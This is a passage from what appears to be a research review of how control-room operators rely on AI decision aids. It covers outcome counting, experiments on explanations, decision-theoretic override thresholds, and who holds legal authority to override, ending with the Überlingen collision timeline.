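In air traffic control, it's also hard to define "right" advice. All the advisories in the MUFASA follow-up resolved the conflict, so if that is enough to make advice right, every rejection was underreliance. If right means the best available solution, nobody knows how many rejections were mistakes, because the researchers didn't establish which solution was best. One controller in the ARTIMATION interviews said he might reject even a good solution because, after accepting someone else's plan, he might be "out of the loop" and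 unable to recover quickly if something went wrong. The same advice could therefore be better for the person who thought of it than for a colleague.

Westin and colleagues suggest that the human can be the best judge where there is no agreed standard for the best solution. That may be true in practice, but it doesn't work for scoring an experiment, because if advice is right whenever the controller accepts it, accepting it can never count as overreliance. Scoring people by their distance from the AI's suggestions has the opposite problem, because no departure can ever count as an improvement.

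A better test would judge the advice independently of both. Researchers could run the recommended action and the operator's alternative from the same moment in the simulator, then compare the closest distance between aircraft, the extra distance flown or the alarms that followed. Experienced controllers who didn't know which plan came from the software could judge what the simulator can't measure, such as how easy each plan would be to abandon. The test would also need to include some recommendations known to be wrong, as some laboratory studies do. If all the advice is safe, researchers can't tell whether an explanation helps operators notice unsafe advice.

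## Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Several experiments outside control rooms have included advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. Most participants were members of the public making everyday judgements, such as whether a used car is overpriced. Two further studies tested argument-based explanations with professionals, but neither counted how often participants rejected wrong advice.

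### Counting four outcomes

A good explanation should make people follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often, so a researcher has to count four outcomes. In this invented example, an operator chooses between two actions 100 times, and the aid is right 75 times:

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 55 | 61 |
| Right advice rejected | 20 | 14 |
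| Wrong advice followed | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 15 | 9 |
| Total followed | 65 | 77 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 |

With explanations, the operator accepts right advice six more times and wrong advice six more times, so acceptance rises by 12 points and accuracy doesn't change. The operator may still be worse off, because following wrong advice in a control room can do far more harm than ignoring right advice.

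An explanation can also raise accuracy without helping people tell good advice from bad. If it makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, and the aid is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points.

An operator who agrees with advice wasn't necessarily influenced by it, since they might have chosen the same action anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, 20 of which asked people to decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then count how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice, and how often people who started out wrong switched after right advice.

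### Agreement that proved nothing

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured all four outcomes with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced. They received advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars. The researchers varied whether the model's overall verdict came with a short written explanation, and whether it came with two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications.

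| Addition | Right advice followed: without, with | Wrong advice rejected: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 69.9%, 74.6% | 40.0%, 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts | 69.8%, 74.7% | 41.9%, 35.8% |

The explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points but showed no sign of helping people spot errors. The small drop in rejections of wrong advice could be due to chance, but the drop with separate verdicts was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

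The separate verdicts changed participants' behaviour only when the two agreed. Participants treated agreement as a reason to accept the advice, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Relying on agreement is sensible when the sources are independent but dangerous when they aren't, as with two alarms that both depend on one load meter.

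Whether such additions are worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Per 100 recommendations, the separate verdicts led people to follow about 3.7 more pieces of right advice and 1.5 more pieces of wrong advice. The verdicts would therefore do net harm if following wrong advice were more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. For the explanations, the threshold is about six times, assuming the uncertain drop is as large as measured.

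People who accepted everything would have been right 75% of the time. The four groups averaged between 62% and 67%, because participants rejected right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. Experienced operators may well do better in their own field, but it isn't safe to assume that most rejected advice is wrong.

### Persuasive explanations

A language model can argue for almost any recommendation, so its fluency might hide errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. GPT-4o's predictions were right roughly 67% to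 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. Each participant made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether it was right.

The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Reliance on the AI did differ (p = 0.03), mainly because people followed it more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The extremely persuasive explanation increased reliance less than the neutral one, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

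In an exploratory analysis, people with explanations followed wrong predictions more often, and in some groups this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. This may explain why the extra reliance didn't improve accuracy. People also took longer to decide with the extremely persuasive explanations, and their decision times varied much more. The timer started only once the full text had appeared, so the delay in a real emergency would be longer.

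About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its prediction, compared with 31% when they saw neutral explanations and 23% to 24% when they saw either of the two persuasive kinds. These differences could be due to chance. Still, the results give designers of control room aids no reason to ask a language model for persuasive wording, and some reason to forbid it.

### How much could an explanation help?

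An explanation may fail because it is poor or because there was little left for it to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal reasoner, who draws every correct inference from the available information. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the score for taking action *a* when the true state is *s*. They define three quantities:

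- The theoretical value is *R*ₓ − *R*₀. Here *R*₀ = maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)] is the best average score from always taking the same action, and *R*ₓ = E[maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*]] is the ideal reasoner's score after seeing all the information *x*.
- The human-complementary value is *R*ₓ − *R*ₕ, where *R*ₕ is the best score the ideal reasoner could get from knowing only what people decided without the explanation.
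- The behavioural value is people's actual average score with the explanation minus their score without it.

Suppose a power line needs relief on 60 of 100 occasions, so always relieving it is right 60% of the time. If the ideal reasoner would be right 95% of the time, the theoretical value is 35 points. But if the operators' own decisions already contain enough information to be right 90% of the time, an explanation can add at most 5 points. One that added 2 points would achieve two-fifths of the possible gain.

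Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from the inputs and the prediction can't help an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can help real people, who overlook information or don't know how to combine it. The proof assumes that people can see all the inputs. If a fuel reading were missing from the controller's screen, for example, an argument that mentioned it would give the controller new information.

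One reanalysis covered two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and without explanations they achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. However, highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the reasons shown.

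In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Most explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already contained, so researchers could have predicted this result from a pilot without explanations.

A control room developer could run the same kind of pilot before building an elaborate display of arguments. The pilot could also test whether operators have information that the sensors miss, by checking whether adding their decisions to the sensor data improves predictions. The score *u* can include a heavy penalty for following dangerous advice. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis used plain accuracy, so it doesn't show whether gains came when the advice was right or when it was wrong.

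### Eight physicians rate three kinds of argument

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians about ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, a faint, and a seizure with a psychological cause. The software filled in three sentence templates:

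- Attribution: because the patient has these two features, this diagnosis is the most likely.
- Counterfactual: if two features had been different, another diagnosis would have been the most likely.
- Exclusion: because of these features, the other diagnoses can probably be ruled out.

The physicians found the attribution arguments the easiest to understand and the most plausible, but they mostly said they wouldn't use any of the three kinds to explain a case to a colleague. They gave the exclusion arguments low ratings, although their own explanations often excluded other diagnoses. In interviews, they wanted to know how reliable the predictions were, and objected to getting the same kinds of argument for easy and difficult cases.

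The study can't show whether arguments improve diagnosis, because the physicians diagnosed each patient only before seeing the explanations. There was also almost nothing to correct, since everyone who gave a diagnosis was right, apart from disagreements about subtypes.

The way the software built the attribution arguments is more worrying. It used a standard method to find the two features that most affected the prediction. If medical experts hadn't listed a feature as relevant to the diagnosis, the software replaced it with a less influential one that they had listed. This makes the argument sound more sensible but makes it less faithful to the model. If the model had made a bad diagnosis because of an irrelevant feature, the physician would have seen a plausible reason instead.

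### Rescheduling with and without a tool

*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing decisions. In the study, 28 employees of Terranova, a company that makes software for utilities, had to repair schedules for field workers, for instance by moving a job from an overloaded worker to a colleague.

The tool uses Dung's kind of argumentation framework. Each argument assigns one job to one worker, and a schedule is a set of such arguments. A good schedule is a stable extension, a set whose arguments don't attack each other but do attack every argument outside the set. The tool looks for three kinds of problem:

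1. Two arguments that give the same job to different workers attack each other, so a schedule can't contain both.
2. An argument that gives a job to a worker without the necessary skill attacks itself.
3. If moving a job would reduce the heaviest workload, the tool deletes the current assignment's attack on the better one. The schedule then fails to attack an argument outside it, and the tool can suggest the move.

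Participants answered about half the questions by hand and half with the tool. By hand, they were right 54% of the time, with a median time of 368 seconds. With the tool, they were right 74% of the time, with a median time of 71 seconds. This is good evidence that the tool helps people repair schedules, but it doesn't show how much the arguments contributed, because the tool also drew charts, calculated costs and listed possible changes. Comparing the tool with and without its explanations would have been more informative.

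The study also used the tool's own checks to decide whether a schedule was correct. Some questions also asked participants for the lowest possible cost, and these revealed the tool's mistakes. On one question, the tool recommended a schedule that wasn't the best available, and every respondent gave an answer that was optimal by the tool's standards. On another, its suggestions looped because a job needed two instruments that different workers held, and only 29% of answers contained a correct schedule. Each result comes from a single question, but they suggest that people who get their reasons from a tool may not look for solutions it has missed.

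### Showing the situation before the advice

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes an earlier set of experiments that tried to improve people's own judgement instead of explaining the AI's. Volunteers played a spacecraft commander who had to approve or abort a landing on Mars. Some first saw three screens of context showing navigation satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry. Everyone then studied six charts of the planned path, made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again.

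The AI's advice was always right for the first 90 participants and right 60% of the time for another 90. In the second group, people with context agreed with wrong advice significantly less often than people without it, though still roughly 40% of the time. They also reported more effort and mental demand.

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared task context with one-sentence explanations, using data from 180 people, some of it from the earlier work. Participants made the right decision about 70% of the time with neither and about 80% with either or both. Those given only explanations were slightly more likely to change their answer to match the AI's.

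The task favoured both kinds of help. The AI failed only in certain weather, which the context screens showed. People with context also saw the AI's assessment of whether conditions were risky, which was always right. The explanations for wrong advice cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the advice, so an attentive reader could spot the problem. Real aids' errors won't always be so easy to detect, but a display can at least show any conditions in which the aid is known to be unreliable.

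*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the underlying evidence said they relied on the AI less, while people who used its explanations said they relied on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have looked for evidence because of that distrust. Some participants also took logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the advice was unreliable, which is an argument for leaving bad reasoning visible.

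### What changes with repeated use

Most of these experiments lasted one session, but operators might use an aid for years. They may get into the habit of accepting its advice, start to ignore it after too many false alarms, or learn when it tends to fail. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes.

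They define four effects, which are easiest to see with invented results from the same day, six months into a trial:

| Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the aid | 80% |
| Got the aid today for the first time | 88% |
| Had the aid throughout | 83% |
| Had the aid until today, then lost it | 74% |

The immediate effect is 88 − 80, a gain of 8 points. The habituation effect is 83 − 88, a loss of 5, so the overall effect is a gain of 3. The skilling effect is 74 − 80, a loss of 6, so operators who lose the aid do worse than colleagues who never had it. A trial that compared only the first and third groups would show a modest benefit but not the loss of skill.

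The habituation figure doesn't show whether operators have stopped checking the advice or started ignoring it. Operators who stop checking will follow more wrong recommendations, while those who ignore the advice will follow fewer right ones. These problems have different remedies, so the trial needs to count how often operators accept and reject both right and wrong recommendations at each stage.

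Many trials randomize whether to show the advice for each decision. This works badly when habits carry over from one decision to the next. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people always have the aid, some never do, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. With six monthly periods, this requires at least 12 people, one for each pattern, and far more for precise results. The method also assumes that one person's use of the aid doesn't affect anyone else, so in a shared control room, assigning whole crews to each pattern would make sense.

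### A trial for control rooms

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices. A control room trial should use experienced operators and compare at least three versions of the same aid: recommendations alone, recommendations with the arguments that produced them, and recommendations with true but irrelevant arguments. The third version is a control, like the randomly highlighted words. If it works as well as the second, the operators aren't benefiting from the reasoning behind the recommendations.

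The trial should include wrong advice with different causes, because arguments probably help with some faults more than others. Operators can see a false premise on the screen, but they have to think of a missing objection themselves, and a neat list of arguments might make them less likely to do so. For each kind of fault, researchers should report the four outcomes, the time taken and what happened next in the simulator.

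Researchers also need to know what operators would have done without the advice. They can ask operators to decide before seeing the recommendation, but this makes operators think about the problem first, which may itself reduce overreliance. It may also be unrealistic when the real task allows only seconds. Using a separate group without the aid avoids these problems, but it shows only what operators do on average.

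The hardest part of testing whether explanations help is collecting enough wrong advice. If operators reject 40% of wrong recommendations without explanations, researchers would need about 390 wrong recommendations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% with explanations. They would need more if each operator contributes several. An aid that is right 95% of the time would have to give about 7,800 recommendations per group to produce 390 wrong ones. A practical trial would therefore have to make the aid wrong more often than it would be in service, and operators who notice will become more suspicious than they would be at work. Researchers could limit this suspicion by keeping the advice reliable for many sessions and putting most of the errors near the end, once habits have formed.

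## When an operator should override the recommendation

Operators must decide whether to follow advice long before anyone runs such a trial. Decision theory offers a rule based on how likely the advice is to be wrong and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The probabilities and severities in the worked examples below are illustrative. The evidence on how well people judge when to override advice comes mostly from courts, forecasting experiments and medicine, and none of it involves argument-based aids.

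### The override threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *F* the cost of following wrong advice and *V* the cost of overriding right advice. Assume for now that the operator's alternative works whenever the advice is wrong. Following then costs *pF* on average and overriding costs (1 − *p*)*V*, so overriding is better when

*pF* > (1 − *p*)*V*, which means *p* > *V* / (*F* + *V*).

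Suppose following wrong advice is ten times as bad as rejecting right advice, with *F* = 100 for the first mistake and *V* = 10 for the second. The operator should then override a recommendation if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 10/110, or about 9%, even if it is probably right. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Its main drawback, according to Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, is that someone has to put a number on every cost in advance. They suggest starting from the probability, *p*, and calculating (1 − *p*)/*p*, the ratio of costs at which the two choices are equally good. An operator who sees a 20% chance that the advice is wrong then only has to judge whether following wrong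 advice would be more than four times as bad as overriding right advice.

### How much a doubt should count

Suppose the aid is wrong 5% of the time, and the operator has doubts in 70% of the wrong cases and 10% of the right ones. Over 1,000 recommendations, this gives:

| | Advice wrong | Advice right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator has doubts | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Operator has no doubts | 15 | 855 | 870 |

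When the operator doubts the advice, the probability that it is wrong therefore rises from 5% to 35/130, or about 27%. This is well above the 9% threshold, although the advice is still right in most of these cases.

But the operator's alternative might fail too. If it works with probability *q* when the advice is wrong, and otherwise ends as badly as following the advice, the threshold becomes *V* / (*qF* + *V*). For an operator whose doubt puts the probability of error at 27%, the average costs are:

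| Chance that the alternative works if the advice is wrong | Threshold | Cost of following | Cost of overriding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 26.9 | 7.3 | Override |
| 50% | 17% | 26.9 | 20.8 | Override |
| 20% | 33% | 26.9 | 28.8 | Follow |

An operator who suspects the advice but has no good alternative may therefore do best to follow it.

The result also depends on how reliable the aid is and how often the operator doubts correct advice. If the aid were wrong only 1% of the time, the same doubt would raise the probability that it is wrong to 7%, below the lowest threshold in the table. If the aid were wrong 5% of the time but the operator doubted 30% of correct advice instead of 10%, that probability would be 11%.

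These rates can change as operators get used to an aid. Wang and Baiocchi cite evidence that early mistakes by an algorithm can make people sceptical of its later advice. People may also doubt the wrong recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If an operator's doubts followed that pattern, a doubt would be a reason to trust the recommendation more.

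### Five grounds for overriding

An argument-based aid lets the operator tie a doubt to a particular part of the justification. Five kinds of doubt seem strong enough to act on, though each calls for something else first:

| Ground | Example | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument contradicts a premise | One gauge shows falling tank pressure, but a second gauge is steady | Check whether the conclusion depends on that premise |
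| The system lacks a relevant fact | The ship's second radar will be free in ten seconds | Enter the fact and recompute |
| The situation is outside the rules | A snowplough is on the runway | Set the recommendation aside and look for a safe alternative |
| The operator is entitled to change a priority | A controller wants to spread delays fairly between flights | Change the priority and recompute |
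| Missing data could reverse the conclusion | The wind is strong and there is no fuel reading | Get the reading, if there is time |

If the aid can take the correction, the operator may not need to override at all, because the recomputed advice may be acceptable.

A false premise matters only if the conclusion depends on it. At time 40 in the runway example, the wind reading was 16 knots and the aircraft had 12 minutes of fuel. If the wind were actually 5 knots, the advice to land would be based partly on a false reading, but it would not change, because low fuel alone is enough to justify landing under those rules. If the aircraft actually had 60 minutes of fuel, the advice would reverse.

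An instrument that contradicts the recommendation may itself be faulty. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013, first published 1995) describes a decision aid for the engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines from the ground. Experienced engineers could recognise a failing sensor from its behaviour, for instance if its reading rose when the quantity could physically only fall. The aid's probability model included such failures.

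When a situation is outside the rules, entering the new fact doesn't help, because no rule can use it. The best control room evidence on this comes from nuclear crews following written emergency procedures, which, like an aid's rules, were written for foreseeable situations. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) analysed 38 cases in training simulators in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. In one emergency, the crews had to find and isolate a leak without explicit guidance, and most tried to do so using schematics and alarm printouts as well as the procedures. In another, most crews detected a leaking relief valve that the procedures didn't cover, because they noticed that the cooling already under way couldn't fully explain the plant's behaviour. However, about 10% of crews had difficulty identifying and responding to the problem.

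Most of the crews dealing with the first leak also kept working through the procedures. An operator can similarly override one step of a recommendation and follow the rest.

A change of priority affects *F* and *V* rather than *p*. Advice that is right by its builders' priorities may be wrong by the operator's. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) allows for this by modelling a decision-maker who may have private information and may also have different aims from the designer. An override alone doesn't show whether private information or different aims caused it, so the operator should record the reason. Some priorities are not the operator's to change, and some have legal limits.

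When data is missing, the controller should usually get it before deciding whether to override. A stability check can show that a fuel reading could reverse the advice, but not how likely that is. If nobody can reach the pilot for the reading, the controller has to estimate that probability and compare it with the threshold.

### Using private information well

The strongest general reason to let people override a system is that they may have private information, meaning relevant facts the system lacks, but they tend to use it badly. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had useful private information. As a result, they stayed too close to the algorithm's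 prediction when they knew something valuable and moved too far from it when they didn't, which increased their errors by 20% to 61%.

In later experiments, telling people which variables the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%, and steering them to depart from its prediction only on the basis of information it lacked reduced errors by 34%. In an argument-based aid, a displayed list of everything the rules take into account would show operators which variables the aid uses.

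How the aid prompts the operator for input may also matter. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking only how much their private information should change the algorithm's forecast. In theory, asking for the adjustment gives better results if people make random errors in handling the data the algorithm already has, and experiments with students and online workers supported this. A control room aid might therefore work better with the prompt "What do you know that isn't shown here?" than with "What would you do?"

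An operator's information may overlap with the aid's. If an operator sees a worrying pressure reading and the aid recommends a shutdown because of the same reading, the operator may feel doubly sure despite having only one piece of evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat the advice as independent of what they already know. When the overlap is low, the advice helps them. When it is moderate, advice from a weak AI can make their decisions worse than having no advice. When it is high, either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the person with the AI's advice.

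An operator who disagrees with the recommendation because of a reading the decision aid has already used may have interpreted that reading better than the aid did, but hasn't added new evidence. A phone report from a technician beside the tank would usually be a stronger reason to override than another look at the same gauge.

### Preferring another solution

An operator who simply prefers another solution has weak grounds for overriding the recommendation, because many control room problems have several acceptable answers. Air traffic controllers rejected 25% of their own earlier solutions when these were disguised as software advice, so some disagreement is likely even when the advice is good.

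Suppose an operator prefers a different action in 25% of the cases where the aid's advice is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. If the advice is wrong 5% of the time, the operator's disagreement raises the probability that it is wrong to only about 8%. This is below the 9% threshold for overriding, even if the operator's alternative is certain to work.

However, if two headings would both keep aircraft safely apart and differ by a few seconds of flying time, *V* is close to zero and a controller can reasonably choose the familiar one, which may also be easier to recover from if something goes wrong. The operator should still have a reason to think *V* is small, rather than assume it because the alternative is theirs.

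An operator's preference can also be the first sign of a better reason to override. A grid operator who dislikes a recommended switching action might remember that a crew is working near that line. The operator should then override because of the crew, whose presence other people can check.

### Holding, checking or moving to a safe state

Operators often have options besides following or overriding the recommendation. They may be able to hold the current state while someone gets more information. Doctors face a similar choice when a test is available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes two thresholds between which testing is worthwhile.

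The same method works for advice. Suppose a check exposes a share *s* of wrong recommendations and clears a share *c* of right ones. If it costs nothing, checking first is better than following at once when

*p* > (1 − *c*)*V* / [(1 − *c*)*V* + *sqF*],

and better than overriding at once when

*p* < *cV* / [*cV* + (1 − *s*)*qF*].

With *s* = 90%, *c* = 95% and an alternative that works half the time, checking is best when the probability of error is between about 1% and 66%. The 27% doubt is well within that range. The average loss would be 15.2 for checking first and 20.8 for overriding at once, so checking is worth doing if the delay adds a loss of less than about 5.6.

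A check is useless when the conclusion is stable. It is also useless when no possible result would change the action, a principle that Horvitz and Barry built into a measure for choosing what to display.

*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013), first published in 1997, distinguishes urgency, where the harm from waiting grows steadily, from a deadline, where waiting does little or no harm until a certain point and then a lot. A tank losing pressure is a case of urgency. A satellite operator with a day left in which a manoeuvre would still help faces something close to a deadline, and can probably wait for better tracking data.

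An operator may also act while holding. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) studies situations where movements made before a final decision affect both what the decision-maker learns and what the final choice will require. For example, sending an aircraft around for another approach gives the controller time to inspect the runway but uses fuel. A small increase in nitrogen flow might show whether a suspect gauge responds.

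A safe state is attractive when the loss from it is the same whether or not the advice is right. If a controlled shutdown meant a loss of 12 in either case, it would be better than following, overriding or checking the advice in the example above. But a supposedly safe state can be dangerous. Shuttle engineers who saw a fault during a critical engine burn could continue the burn, halt it or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, but halting too early could force it to ditch in the ocean or miss a chance to re-enter the atmosphere.

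### Deciding under time pressure

Waiting can change the right decision even if the operator learns nothing new. In the earlier example, overriding was better when the alternative had a 50% chance of working, but following the recommendation was better at 20%. If the chance fell from 50% to 20% while the operator was thinking, overriding would no longer be justified. If the same fall happened during a check, the average loss from checking first would rise to 22.4, so overriding immediately would have been better.

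*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013; first published in 1991) describes a medical program called Protos that accounts for how treatments lose value with delay. As a treatment loses value, Protos requires a higher probability of disease to justify it. Protos also determines when to stop calculating. In one simplified case of possible severe breathing trouble, it stopped after 20 seconds because more analysis was no longer worth the delay. In a less urgent version, it continued for 40 seconds, until it had proved that no further calculation could change the decision.

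Few operators could do such calculations in an emergency, and intuition may be a poor substitute. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, most doctors said they would treat possible tuberculosis only if its probability was at least 20% to 50%, but the threshold calculated from costs and benefits was around 2% to 3%. This may be because doctors feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. Operators might feel the same about overriding, since a bad outcome is more clearly their own doing if they overrode the recommendation than if they followed it.

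*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarises research by Snyder and others which found that time pressure makes people rely more on advice. Operators in a hurry could therefore dismiss well-founded doubts about a recommendation along with unfounded ones.

Waiting for an explicit instruction can also be dangerous. In one of the emergencies that Roth and colleagues studied, the procedures let crews start a safety system if conditions got worse. Starting it would help with the leaking valve but might delay the recovery of cooling. Most crews didn't realise that the decision was theirs, and most let conditions get worse until they met a criterion with clearer guidance. If operators may have to decide in seconds, they would be safer agreeing on specific override conditions beforehand and practising how to apply them.

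### The case against frequent overrides

The strongest evidence against frequent overrides comes from courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's advice to release or detain defendants before trial. It compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a preference for releasing more people doesn't count as a mistake.

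When judges overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests rose by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. In their overrides, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that the study covered only 62 judges. Bail decisions also differ from control room decisions in many ways, especially because a judge doesn't see the consequences on a screen as they happen.

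Overriding recommendations at random would give poor results. If an aid is wrong 5% of the time, 100 random overrides would reject, on average, 5 wrong recommendations and 95 right ones. Even if the alternative always worked, these overrides would prevent 500 units of loss (100 for each wrong recommendation) and cause 950 (10 for each right one).

The case against overriding gets stronger as decision aids improve. In Amin and colleagues' model, the AI alone eventually does better than a person using its advice, unless people also get better at using that advice.

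Operators know things that are missing from their systems. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth describes a field study at two Canadian nuclear plants, where operators had found ways to remove meaningless changes from their displays, make important information easier to see and create information that the designers had not intended.

An override policy can be good even if most overrides turn out to be mistakes. The operator who doubts 130 of 1,000 recommendations would be wrong about 95 of them. If the alternative works half the time, overriding on every doubt still reduces the total loss from 5,000 to 4,200. Judging operators only by how many of their overrides were necessary would discourage them from following this policy.

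The bail study suggests that limiting the number of overrides would be a poor solution, because the better and worse judges overrode at similar rates. They also had similar years of experience, but they used private information differently. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. An operator who rejects sound advice because of a recent accident at another plant would make a similar mistake.

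Reviewing the reasons for overrides would therefore be better than counting them. A control room could log the operator's reason for each override and later check whether the advice had been wrong. Over time, this would show which reasons usually justify an override, and give operators better estimates than the invented 70% and 10%. But after an override, nobody sees what following the recommendation would have done. Angelova and colleagues faced the same problem with detained defendants, and had to use other judges' decisions to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. A control room with a good simulator could test the rejected action there instead.

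## Who has the authority to override

The expected-cost rule assumes that operators are free to choose, but the law sometimes requires a particular action. European pilots, for example, must follow a collision avoidance advisory even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. A US nuclear crew, by contrast, may break the terms of the plant's licence in an emergency. The evidence on these powers comes from laws, official guidance and an accident investigation, none of which deals specifically with argument-based aids.

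### Departing from a nuclear licence

A US nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which limit how the crew may run the reactor. Two paragraphs of federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), let the crew depart from them in an emergency. The NRC's *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency* proposed this power in 1982, to make clear that plants could act in this way. There are three conditions:

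1. The action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety.
2. No action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.
3. A licensed senior operator approves it. According to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, this is the lowest-ranking person who may do so.

Part 53, a newer and optional licensing framework, sets the same test. In the July 2026 eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, it also allows a "generally licensed reactor operator" to give approval.

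The authority to override applies to the licence, not to software advice. If an aid recommends closing a valve and the crew would rather start a pump, they don't need this authority as long as the licence permits both actions. If the aid recommends a step that breaks the licence, a qualified person must still approve it. Saving expensive equipment isn't a sufficient reason to break the licence unless the public is also at risk.

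A decision aid in the control room could change how the second condition applies. The condition is met if no lawful alternative was immediately apparent, even if one existed, so it protects a crew who think of a better option the next day. But an aid that displays a lawful alternative may make it apparent, and a crew who ignored the display might then have to explain why that option wouldn't have given enough protection.

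### Why pilots follow the advisory

Most airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, independently of air traffic control. It first warns the crew about traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

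The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), gives pilots 5 seconds to begin responding to an advisory, or 2.5 seconds if the advisory reverses or calls for a faster climb or descent. Pilots therefore have no time to examine the system's reasoning, and the system doesn't show it. The EU regulation on EUR-Lex (2025) defines an advisory as an indication "recommending a manoeuvre", although pilots have very little freedom to refuse it.

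The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 shows why. A Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 were flying at about 36,000 feet on tracks that crossed at right angles. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last 50 seconds:

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic warning | Traffic warning |
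| 21:34:49 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | Advisory to descend, which the crew follows | Advisory to climb, as the crew begins to descend |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | Advisory to descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports the descent, but the controller doesn't hear | |
| 21:35:24 | | Advisory to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

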